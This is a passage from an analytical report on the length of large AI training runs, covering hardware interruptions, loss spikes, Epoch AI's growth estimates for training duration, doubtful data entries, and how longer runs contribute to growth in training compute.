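Teams also keep spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 machines with eight GPUs each, with four more machines in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. The team replaced the faulty machine with a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint. The run produced 360 checkpoints in total.

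Some failures are harder to notice because the job hangs without an error message. In May 2026, one of Argonne's jobs stopped making progress after step 37. A monitoring program waited 30 minutes, stopped the job, replaced one machine and restarted the job while nobody was watching. Without such a program, a run that hangs on a Friday evening could sit idle all weekend.

### The interruption records of OPT-175B and Llama 3.1

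Meta published unusually detailed records for two of its runs. For OPT-175B, it released the team's logbook along with the paper. Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures caused an estimated 105 or more restarts and led them to remove more than 100 host machines over two months. If each host held eight GPUs, as is usual, the cluster had only 124 hosts at a time. Some hosts may have been removed and returned more than once.

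For Llama 3.1, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to update firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 had the following causes:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPUs | 148 | 35% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
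| Unplanned maintenance of host machines | 32 | 8% |
| Other parts of host machines | 21 | 5% |
| Communication timeouts of unknown cause | 7 | 2% |

The shares here are recalculated from Meta's counts because one of the published percentages appears to be wrong. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 unexpected interruptions is 35.3%. The error also affects the paper's total for all GPU problems, which should be 64% instead of 58.7%. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

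Useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, so at most 130 hours of the 54 days were unproductive, or about 17 minutes per interruption. OPT-175B lost around 30 of its 63 days, or about seven hours per restart. Some of that loss came from unstable training, so the comparison overstates how much faster Meta became at recovering from hardware failures.

Automation explains much of the improvement. For Llama 3.1, Meta shortened startup and checkpointing and built tools that located faults quickly. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. This was unusual, since *L4* found that 89.9% of the failures it studied required someone to analyze the logs in detail.

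OPT's machines also broke down more often, about once every 75 days per host, again assuming eight GPUs per host. BLOOM had one GPU failure per host every 170 to 340 days, and Llama 3.1 had one hardware interruption per host about every 340 days. Llama 3.1 had more interruptions in total because it used about 2,000 hosts.

*TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for reducing time lost to interruptions, cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. If failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, the Llama 3 figure would be half an hour, so reliability evidently varies between clusters as well as with their size.

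Hardware problems can also slow a run without stopping it. A single slow GPU can slow down thousands of others, and it is hard to find because it still works. Llama 3.1's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat.

### Loss spikes

Some interruptions come from the training process itself. The loss, which measures the model's errors, normally falls throughout training, but in a loss spike it suddenly jumps. Sometimes it comes back down without help. If the model keeps getting worse, the team has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

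Google saw dozens of loss spikes while training PaLM. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the team restarted training from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. The same paper describes a 546-billion-parameter model that recovered from most of its spikes within about a dozen steps, without skipping batches.

The OPT-175B team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a different optimizer, which they abandoned when progress stalled, and a newer version of their training software, which helped. They did all of this during the main run, so the experiments made it longer.

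OPT's number format seems to have caused part of its trouble. Its parameters were stored as 16-bit numbers with a narrow range, so the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor to keep very small values from being rounded to zero. When training became unstable, that factor often fell to zero. BLOOM's team had similar problems in early experiments and switched to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range. They reported that the final run had a single loss spike and recovered quickly. Foreman lists "frequent loss spikes" for BLOOM, but the developers' account is the better source.

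By 2024, loss spikes caused little delay in training the leading open models. Meta saw few during Llama 3.1's training and did not need to intervene, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. These reports cover successful runs, however, and developers rarely publish the history of runs they abandoned.

Researchers still do not know exactly what causes the spikes in large runs. One possibility is that the updates become too large for the shape of the loss. If the loss is pictured as a valley and each update as a step downhill, a long step in a steep valley can overshoot the bottom and land higher on the other side. In a standard simplified model, this happens when the step size multiplied by the valley's curvature exceeds 2. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters in which the loss rises tenfold within two steps before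 the model settles in a flatter part of the valley.

### Long runs with little compute

BLOOM trained for about three weeks longer than GPT-4, but GPT-4 used 57 times as much compute because it trained on about 65 times as many GPUs. The models below trained for roughly three to six months.

| Model | Duration | Training compute (FLOP) | Average FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 90 days | 9.3 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
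| AlexaTM 20B | 120 days | 2.0 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| BLOOM | 117 days | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²¹ |
| Falcon-180B | 180 days | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²² |
| GPT-4 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 89 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 × 10²³ |

GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research group EleutherAI, used about 1/400 of the compute of Llama 3.1 but took almost exactly as long to train. The longest run in the table, for Falcon-180B from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, used 4,096 GPUs. Long runs on modest clusters continued after 2024. The *Salamandra Technical Report* estimates a training time of 215 days for a 40-billion-parameter model that was still in training in early 2025.

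Organizations with large clusters could do the same amount of training much faster. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a model that writes computer programs, used slightly more compute than Amazon's AlexaTM 20B but finished training in six days, compared with 120 for AlexaTM. A trend across all notable models therefore partly reflects who trained them. If more universities and public projects publish large models, the average duration can rise even when the leading companies' runs stay the same length.

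DeepSeek-V3 took less time to train than the other leading models of 2024, even though DeepSeek used a fairly small cluster. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 3.7 days per trillion tokens on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, so the full 14.8 trillion tokens took 54 days. Training the model to handle longer texts would have taken another 2.4 days on the same cluster, and post-training only about two and a half hours. DeepSeek reported that the model performed comparably to leading closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

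The run was short mainly because the model needed less computation. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, 37 billion out of 671 billion. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total. DeepSeek also sped up training by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and by having GPUs compute while they exchanged data.

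*Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some observers have doubted DeepSeek's figures. The GPU-hours seem at least plausible, because under the compute identity they imply an average of about 343 trillion operations per second per GPU, close to the 342 trillion for Llama 3.1. The 57 days also depend on the cluster size, for which DeepSeek's report is the only source.

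## How estimates of the trend changed, 2022 to 2025

In 2022, Epoch AI thought that longer training runs had little effect on the growth of training compute. By 2025 it had published estimates that training duration was growing by 1.2x to 1.5x per year. Most of the change came from better data, and much of the remaining spread between estimates reflects the choice of starting year.

### The published estimates

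In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) attributed the growth of training compute to better hardware and higher spending. They acknowledged in a note that runs were also getting longer, but believed the effect was small because "a few data-points" they had looked at seemed to rise linearly.

If training runs lengthen by a fixed number of days each year, the extra time increases compute by a smaller percentage each year. At ten more days a year, going from 10 days to 20 doubles the compute, but going from 90 to 100 adds only 11%. If run length instead grows by 1.4x a year, it adds 40% to compute every year.

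In 2023, a student project mentored by Epoch AI researchers combined several of Epoch's datasets. Only 95 of the 746 runs had enough information to use, mainly because few had a recorded length. The project found no relationship, on average, between a run's year and its length. The longest run of each year did get longer, but this could have been an artifact of having many more runs from 2019 to 2022 than from earlier years. The more runs a year has, the longer its longest run is likely to be, even if nothing else has changed.

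The trend was probably missing because of which runs were in the sample. Epoch's later table lists the durations of 131 runs published from 2013 to 2022, and a line fitted to those durations rises by about 1.2x per year.

Epoch AI's *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024) gives a growth factor of 1.2x per year for notable models since 2010, excluding fine-tuned models. That figure is from the current version, which includes data up to July 2025, so it may differ from the one first published.

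Several estimates for larger models followed. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, estimates that training duration grew 26% per year for notable models and around 50% per year for frontier models. Epoch AI's analysis of why training compute grew gives a more precise 53% per year for frontier models. Emberson and Edelman's *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025) gives 40% per year for the largest language models.

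| Source | Models | Start | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson | Notable, not fine-tuned | 2010 | 1.2x | – |
| EPRI | Notable | 2010 | 1.26x | – |
| EPRI | Top 10 by compute | 2018 | about 1.5x | – |
| Epoch AI | Frontier | 2018 | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x (10th to 90th percentile) |
| Emberson and Edelman | Top 5 language models by compute | 2020 | 1.4x | 1.3x–1.5x (90% interval) |

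The two estimates of growth since 2010 probably describe the same trend, but over 15 years, growth of 1.2x per year makes runs 15 times as long, while 1.26x makes them 32 times as long. The overview page of Epoch AI's database gives an even lower figure, a fourfold increase in ten years, or about 1.15x per year.

Epoch AI expects growth in training duration to slow to between 10% and 20% per year through 2030, because short development cycles are an advantage when AI is progressing quickly. EPRI calculates that annual growth of 15% would lengthen a 100-day run to about 200 days in five years. At 26%, it would reach 318 days.

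### How to fit the trend

The line fitted to the logarithms of the durations has the form

ln(duration) = *a* + *b* × publication date

The values of *a* and *b* are those that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. The growth factor is *e* raised to the power *b*. Taking logarithms turns constant percentage growth into a straight line and keeps a 300-day run from outweighing dozens of short ones.

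A line fitted to all 185 models in Epoch AI's table has training duration growing by a factor of 1.24 per year, with a 90% interval of about 1.18 to 1.30. The line rises from a little over one day in mid-2010 to 26 days at the start of 2025. Publication date explains only about a fifth of the variation, and a typical run is four or five times longer or shorter than the line predicts.

Epoch AI's ranges come from bootstrapping. For a dataset of 38 models, the computer draws 38 at random, allowing repeats, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a line to that sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 90% of the slopes form the 90% interval. For its frontier estimate, Epoch drew 500 such samples and reported the middle 80% of the slopes, so its range would be wider if it used a 90% interval, as Emberson and Edelman did.

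Bootstrapping measures how much the result depends on which recorded models are in the sample. It can't correct wrong durations or account for models whose developers never published a duration.

### Why the growth factors differ

The published estimates cover different groups of models and start in different years, and comparing them directly doesn't show the effect of each difference. Epoch's table can be used to separate the two effects by fitting lines to different parts of it. The next table shows the resulting growth factors, with the number of models in parentheses. Models are ranked by training compute at release, but only against others with a recorded duration, so some would not make Epoch's own top 5 or top 10.

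| Models | Since 2010 | Since 2018 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1.24x (185) | 1.36x (135) | 1.31x (109) |
| Top 10 by compute | – | 1.56x (50) | 1.33x (37) |
| Top 5 language models by compute | – | – | 1.33x (24) |

The results are close to the published ones, but since 2020 training times in all three groups have grown at about the same rate. The higher figure for frontier models depends on including 2018 and 2019, when some of the largest models still trained very quickly. BERT-Large took four days, a large translation model from Facebook and Google took 29 hours, and another language model from Google took 13 hours. A trend line that starts in 2020 leaves out most of the jump from these runs to runs of several weeks.

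Epoch AI tested other starting years from 2017 to 2019 and got similar results, but it didn't test a start in 2020. It also tried the top 5 and top 15 models instead of the top 10 and found no statistically significant differences.

The estimates since 2020 are also less certain than those for the whole table. For the 24 leading language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.1x to 1.6x. That range includes both the 1.2x estimate for notable models and the 1.5x estimate for frontier models, so the sample is too small to show that the growth rates differ.

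### A check without fitting a line

Medians give a simpler check, because a few extreme or mistaken entries hardly affect them. The median duration in Epoch's table was 3 days for models published from 2010 to 2014 and 28 days for those published from 2023 to mid-2025.

| Published | Models | Median, all | Median, language models | Median, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 27 | 3.0 days | 3.0 days (9 models) | 2.5 days (18) |
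| 2015–2019 | 49 | 4.2 days | 2.5 days (21) | 9 days (28) |
| 2020–2022 | 68 | 14 days | 18 days (40) | 10.5 days (28) |
| 2023–mid-2025 | 41 | 28 days | 53 days (23) | 14 days (18) |

The middle publication dates of the earliest and latest groups are 10.6 years apart. The growth factor is therefore

(28 ÷ 3)^(1 ÷ 10.6) = 1.23x per year,

which agrees well with the fitted line.

The medians also show that growth accelerated. The median grew by 7% per year between the first two periods, by about 38% per year from the second period to 2020–2022, and by 47% per year from then to the latest period. A single growth factor since 2010 averages nearly a decade of slow growth with a few years of fast growth.

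Language models account for most of the acceleration. Their median training time was slightly lower in 2015–2019 than in 2010–2014 and then rose about twentyfold. Between the earliest and latest periods, it grew by about 1.3x per year, compared with 1.2x for the other models, which include image generators, game-playing systems and models of proteins.

Language models also grew from a third of the earliest group in the table to more than half of the latest. This shift could raise the overall median even if neither language models nor other models took longer to train. Its effect on the long-run trend is small, though. Averaging the two growth rates with language models fixed at a third still gives about 1.2x per year.

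Some notable models still train in less than a day. The shortest run in the table since 2023 took 43 minutes and trained Swift, a robotics system from Intel Labs. Microsoft's code-writing model CODEFUSION took 11 hours. Such models lower the median duration for notable models but don't affect the frontier estimates, because they use little compute.

### Doubtful entries

The second-longest duration in Epoch's table, 272 days for DreamerV3, is almost certainly wrong. DreamerV3, a system from DeepMind and the University of Toronto, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that this took nine days on one GPU. An earlier system also took nine days but used 720 GPUs, so the 272 days don't seem to come from that system either. One guess is that they are GPU time added up over several runs.

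Epoch's compute figure for DreamerV3, 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, also needs checking. A single A100 would have to run at 91% of its peak speed to do that much computation in nine days, and well-run training usually achieves about half that.

The 180-day training time given for Falcon-180B is more plausible but also uncertain. EPRI calls it the longest disclosed run among recent large models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that training used up to 4,096 A100s. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size would complete the training compute listed by Epoch, 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in 86 days, less than half as long.

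However, the cluster was smaller for part of the run. The Falcon team planned to add machines during training and designed its checkpoints so that the run could resume on a different number of GPUs. It also started with small batches and increased their size over the first 100 billion tokens, which suited a growing cluster. An average of about 1,960 GPUs at 40% utilization would account for the full 180 days. Long stoppages could also explain part of the difference.

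For xAI's Grok 3, the table gives 90 days, whereas EPRI suggests around 120. EPRI assumes that training started as soon as the Memphis cluster came online, on 2 September, and counts to the end of pretraining in early January. The white paper puts the September date in 2023, but the year must be 2024, since the period would otherwise be 16 months.

Earlier sections described other doubtful durations, including those for GPT-3, OPT-175B and Llama 2-70B. The next table shows how changing each one affects the fitted growth factors.

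| Change to Epoch's table | All 185 models | 24 leading language models since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24x | 1.33x |
| DreamerV3: 9 days instead of 272 | 1.23x | Not in this group |
| Falcon-180B: 86 days instead of 180 | 1.24x | 1.31x |
| Llama 2-70B: 35 days instead of 72 | 1.24x | 1.31x |
| OPT-175B: 63 days instead of 33 | 1.24x | 1.33x |
| Grok 3: 120 days instead of 90 | 1.24x | 1.35x |
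| GPT-3: 30 days instead of 15 | 1.24x | 1.29x |
| GPT-3: 148 days instead of 15 | 1.24x | 1.19x |

The long-run trend barely changes. It covers 185 models over 15 years, so no single mistake has much influence. Leaving out a correct entry can matter more. For example, dropping a 2010 language model from Johns Hopkins University would raise the growth factor to 1.25x, because its 21-day training run is a long one at the very start of the period.

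The trend for leading language models is much less robust, mainly because GPT-3 comes so near its start. The table's durations of 30 and 148 days for GPT-3 assume that OpenAI used 5,000 and 1,000 GPUs, respectively, instead of 10,000. Making all the changes for this group together gives a trend of 1.26x if GPT-3 used 5,000 GPUs and 1.17x if it used 1,000. The 1,000-GPU case is extreme, but nothing OpenAI has published rules it out.

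OpenAI Five has the opposite effect on the frontier trend since 2018. Its ten-month run was near the start of the period, so it makes later growth look slower. Removing it raises the growth factor for the top 10 models from 1.56x to 1.61x. Keeping the run but counting the 180 days of actual training that Berner and colleagues report, instead of 296, raises the factor only to 1.57x.

### Missing models

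Missing durations are a larger problem than wrong ones, because nobody can check them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an unpublished draft, identified 42 language models since 2020 that were in the top 5 by compute at release. Only 19 of those models had estimates of both compute and duration.

The 38 models in the published 1.4x estimate are also hard to reconcile with these numbers. Epoch AI describes them as top-5 language models with a known duration, but at most 24 models in its table qualify. Epoch may have added durations since it compiled the table, or 38 may be the count before it removed models without a known duration.

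The missing runs make the estimate less precise, and could also bias it if they aren't typical. They may well not be, since companies that disclose little could use their large clusters to finish the same training sooner. But a company that trains a much larger model may need just as long despite its larger cluster.

Missing durations could change the estimated growth rate. Suppose true growth among models with known durations is 1.4x per year over five years, and durations are missing for half the models in the second half of that period. If the missing runs were 30% longer than the known ones, growth for the whole group would be about 1.46x per year. If they were 30% shorter, it would be about 1.33x. Both figures are within the published interval of 1.3x to 1.5x, but they differ by more than half its width.

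Epoch AI's own results show a similar effect. Epoch found that chip speed grew 1.41x per year, the number of chips 1.69x and training duration 1.53x. The product of these rates is 3.6x, below the 4.2x growth in training compute. Epoch attributes the difference to missing data, which meant that each rate was estimated from a different set of models. When it used only models with all three figures, the product was 4.3x.

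The draft on compute scaling has a similar mismatch. It gives growth of 4.8x per year for training compute and 3.2x for the compute that the same hardware could supply in a fixed one-year run. Dividing the first by the second implies that durations grew 1.5x per year, slightly more than the 1.4x stated in the draft. Epoch calculated the first growth factor from all models with known compute but the second from only 19 models.

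### Which models count as notable

The trend for notable models also depends on the rules for including them. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify through citations, training cost, number of users, state-of-the-art results or historical significance. The citation threshold is now 5,000, up from 1,000 in Epoch's September 2025 overview.

Older models have had more time to collect citations, so a new model is more likely to qualify in another way, such as by its training cost. That cost must exceed $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, whichever is higher. Expensive models tend to have long training runs, so the rule probably makes recent durations look somewhat longer relative to older ones. When a developer releases several versions of a model, Epoch also favors the one that used the most compute.

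Epoch describes its database's coverage as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, fair for those from 2010 to 2018, and probably worse in specialized fields such as audio. The database has only 131 language models from 2010 to 2018, compared with 1,801 since then. The early part of any trend therefore depends on a small selection of models, most of which became well known.

### Release dates and the end of the data

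Because the trend uses release dates instead of training dates, a change in the usual delay between the two would affect the slope. For example, if developers waited a year to release models in 2020 but three months in 2025, models released five years apart would have been trained 5.75 years apart, and an estimate of 1.4x per year would fall to 1.34x.

Gopher shows that delays of a year occurred, but too few training dates are known to tell whether delays have generally become shorter. Imprecise publication dates are a smaller problem. Epoch AI enters the 15th when it knows only the month and 1 July when it knows only the year, so the error is at most about six months.

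Only 13 of the table's 185 models date from 2024 or later, and only three from 2025: Grok 3 at 90 days, LG's language model EXAONE 4.0 at 133 days, and FGN, an earth-science model from Google DeepMind, at three days. Removing all three leaves the growth factor at 1.24x, so the estimate doesn't show whether runs kept getting longer in 2025.

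## How much longer runs added to the growth of training compute

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in frontier models' training compute since 2018, and for about an eighth of the growth among all notable models since 2010. If frontier runs stop getting longer, compute will grow about 2.7x per year instead of 4.2x, unless developers enlarge their clusters faster than before.

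### Dividing growth into shares

Training compute is a product of factors such as chip count and run length, so increases in them multiply. If a developer uses four times as many chips for twice as long, compute rises eightfold, which is three doublings. Two come from the chips and one from the extra time, so the longer run accounts for a third of the growth.

Logarithms do the same for factors that aren't powers of two:

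share of a factor = ln(its growth factor) ÷ sum of the logarithms of all the growth factors

Epoch AI applied this method to the top 10 models by compute since 2018. Its median growth factors give these shares:

| Factor | Growth per year | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 0.525 | 41% |
| Training duration | 1.53x | 0.425 | 33% |
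| All three | 3.65x | 1.294 | 100% |

The share of compute growth due to longer runs is uncertain because the duration trend is uncertain. If the other two rates stayed the same, the share would be 27% at the low end of Epoch's range for the duration trend (1.37x per year) and 38% at the high end (1.71x per year).

The three factors multiply to 3.65x, less than the 4.17x growth in compute, mainly because of the missing data described earlier. Compute grew 4.27x for models with all three figures, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between that and 4.17x.

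The three factors also leave out utilization. Epoch had utilization estimates for only 22 of the models, and among those it rose about 1.1x per year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. Including it would attribute 7% of the growth to utilization and lower duration's share to 31%. It would also raise the product to 4.0x, but it probably doesn't explain the gap, since the models with complete data reach 4.27x without it.

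Other choices of models and dates change the split only slightly. With the top 5 models instead of the top 10, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth instead of 40%. Starting in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6x per year, which would make the share of duration 30% if the other rates stayed the same.

### How the share depends on the sample

The share changes much more with a later start or a wider group of models.

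| Models | Start | Growth in duration | Growth in compute | Share of duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 by compute | 2018 | 1.53x | 3.65x (product) | 33% |
| Top 10 by compute | 2018 | 1.53x | 4.17x (measured) | 30% |
| Top 5 language models | 2020 | 1.4x | 4.8x | 21% |
| All notable models | 2010 | 1.2x | 4.4x | 12% |

Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute for notable models at 4.4x in its summary but 4.7x in its table of results, which covers 428 models. Longer runs account for 12% of the growth with either figure. This share is low because typical runs hardly lengthened in the 2010s, while compute grew quickly.

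The figure for language models since 2020 conflicts with Epoch AI's unpublished draft, which attributes about one-third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs. The draft's own growth rates, 1.4x for duration and 4.8x for compute, give only 21%. Emberson and Edelman instead attribute one-third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, which fits the data better. The share is larger when counted from 2018 because it includes the jump from runs of a few days in 2018 and 2019 to runs of weeks, which also raised the duration trend for frontier models.

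Comparing individual models gives an even wider range of estimates. Llama 3.1-405B used 121 times as much compute as GPT-3 and 4.5 times as much computing time, so duration accounts for 32% of that increase in compute. Duration accounts for 15% of the increase from OPT-175B to Llama 3.1-405B. If OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1,000 GPUs instead of 10,000, Llama 3.1's run was shorter than GPT-3's and duration's contribution is negative.

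### What "about one-third" means

Longer runs account for one-third of the growth rate of training compute, but their effect on total compute is larger. Over seven years, the three factors in Epoch's analysis multiply compute by about 8,600. If runs had not lengthened, the other two factors would have multiplied it by about 440, and the final models would have used 95% less compute.

The split also doesn't show what developers would have done if long runs had been impossible. They might have bought more chips or accepted smaller models.

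The one-third figure also doesn't separate higher spending from better hardware. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending. This is consistent with the one-third figure, because running the same cluster for twice as long takes twice the chip-hours, so part of the higher spending paid for longer runs. Epoch AI notes that a longer run adds compute without requiring more chips or more power, although it uses more energy in total.

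The one-third figure covers only the training runs of released models. It excludes experiments, abandoned runs, and the chips used to serve models to users.

### If training runs stop getting longer

Removing the growth in duration from the measured growth in compute gives

4.17 ÷ 1.53 = 2.7x per year.

Multiplying the growth in chip speed by the growth in the number of chips gives a slightly lower figure, 2.4x. The difference comes from the same missing data as before.

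Training compute grows tenfold in about 19 months at 4.17x per year, and in 28 months at 2.7x. After four years at the slower rate, the largest models would be trained with about 55 times today's compute, instead of about 300 times at the faster rate.

If run duration keeps growing by 10% to 20% per year, as Epoch AI expects through 2030, training compute would grow 3.0x to 3.3x per year.

Developers could also compensate with larger clusters. To keep compute growing at the old rate without lengthening runs further or improving chips faster, they would have to multiply the number of chips in a run by 2.6 each year instead of 1.69, doubling it every nine months instead of every 16.

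They could do this by building faster or, as Emberson and Edelman suggest, by spreading a run across several clusters. According to Epoch AI's draft, OpenAI and Google have already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro this second way.

### Actual runs and one-year runs

The same draft also measures the effect of duration by estimating how much compute each cluster could have supplied in a full year. Epoch divided each model's training compute by its training duration to get the cluster's average speed, then multiplied that speed by the number of seconds in a year. Because these hypothetical runs all last a year, their compute grows only when clusters become larger, faster or better used.

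Actual training compute grew 4.8x per year, with a 90% interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. Compute for the hypothetical one-year runs grew 3.2x per year, with an interval of 2.3x to 4.3x. The intervals overlap slightly, and some of the difference may come from the smaller sample behind the second rate. Emberson and Edelman's published article doesn't include this comparison.

Applying the method to four well-known models shows where the difference comes from:

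| Model | Published | Duration | Actual compute (FLOP) | One-year run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1 × 10²³ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 24 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the compute used in a training run moved much closer to what its cluster could provide in a year. After GPT-4, the cluster's one-year capacity stayed at about four times the compute used. Training compute still grew 17-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3, or about 4.3x per year, but longer runs did not contribute to that growth.

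This suggests that clusters can grow fast enough to make up for run durations staying constant, at least for two years. The evidence is thin, though, because GPT-4's duration comes from a leak and Epoch derived Grok 3's compute partly from an estimated training time. If Grok 3 trained for 120 days, as EPRI suggests, the longer run multiplied compute by about 1.3.

### Growth in the supply of chips

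A developer must take a larger share of the world's chip supply to enlarge its training cluster faster than that supply grows. Epoch AI's draft estimated that the computing power of frontier training clusters grew 2.4x per year, close to the 2.3x growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. But the one-year comparison in the same draft implies 3.2x. If that figure is more accurate, training clusters were already growing faster than the chip supply.

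Supply has since grown a little faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, and on 18 November that total computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. The growth rate for quarterly sales was about 6x per year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in large numbers. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

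If run durations stay constant, growth of 2.5x to 2.6x per year in the world's computing power is nearly enough for training compute to grow 2.7x per year. For training compute to grow 4.17x per year, the largest runs would have to increase their share of the world's computing power by about 1.6x every year.

The largest training run's share of the world's AI computing power could keep rising for a while. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The largest single data center then had computing power equal to 470,000 H100s, about 3% of an estimated world total of 16 million. If one training run used that whole data center, and the largest run's share grew 1.6x per year, it would take about three years to reach the share OpenAI used for all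 its work, including research and serving its models.

OpenAI's share of the world's computing power is rising too, because its computing power grew about 4x per year while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In You's illustration, the top two developers start with 20% of the total and increase their computing power a third faster than the world does, which would give them about 80% within five years. After that, growth of 4x per year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, and that spending could already be $1 trillion in 2027.

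Individual sites have also been growing faster than the total supply. Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that the record for the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x per year. If the largest run always used all of the largest site, compute could grow at that rate without runs getting longer. But the sites planned at the time imply slower growth of about 2.7x per year, from the record of 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 to the 3.7 million that the largest planned site would have at the start of 2028.

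Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and finishing. This delay applies most directly to a company's total stock of chips. A company can still scale up its largest training run faster than its stock by taking chips from other work.

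### Why more chips can't always replace time

Even with unlimited chips, a developer couldn't make a training run arbitrarily short, because GPUs have to exchange results and some parts of training have to happen in sequence.

Developers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers. In tensor parallelism, GPUs split the large matrix multiplications within a layer. Falcon-180B combined 64-way data parallelism with eight-way pipeline and eight-way tensor parallelism, using 4,096 GPUs in total. Developers can also place the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs.

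Each method gives every GPU a smaller piece of work as the cluster grows, and GPUs process smaller pieces less efficiently. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations but only about 3*d*² memory reads and writes. Halving *d* cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. If a developer keeps dividing the work, the GPUs eventually spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

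Larger batches would give each GPU more to do, and they would also reduce the number of consecutive steps. But their benefit shrinks beyond a certain size. A model of this effect, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, take from earlier work, is

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half the progress it would make with an infinitely large batch. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so twice the computation per step brings only a third more progress. A batch ten times the critical size brings about 1.8 times the progress of one at the critical size, so a developer who used ten times as many GPUs to process it would shorten the run by less than half.

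The critical batch size rises as a model improves, so a developer can enlarge the batches during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill and colleagues did this with a 1-billion-parameter model, which took 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly better loss. They found a similar pattern in the critical batch size of a 7-billion-parameter model, but both models are far smaller than frontier models.

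### The minimum length of a run

Every step also takes a minimum amount of time, however many GPUs share it. Each batch has to pass through the layers in order and back again, with a short delay, or latency, at each multiplication. The shortest possible run is

minimum duration = number of steps × 4 × number of layers × latency

The 4 stands for two multiplications per layer in each direction. Epoch AI uses 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, which gives a minimum of about 4.3 milliseconds per step. Llama 3.1's steps averaged 6.4 seconds, about 1,500 times as long. At the minimum step time, its 1.2 million planned steps would take less than an hour and a half, but only on an impractically large cluster whose GPUs would be mostly idle.

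Latency matters more for larger models because they need more training data and therefore more steps. With 20 training tokens per parameter, batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month limit, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Under these assumptions, adding chips would not allow a larger run in three months.

Efficiency starts to fall long before that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs to find the point at which utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The table gives their results for models that use all their parameters for every token, and a later revision from Epoch AI's summary of the work.

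| Assumptions | Compute at which efficiency falls (FLOP) |
|---|---|
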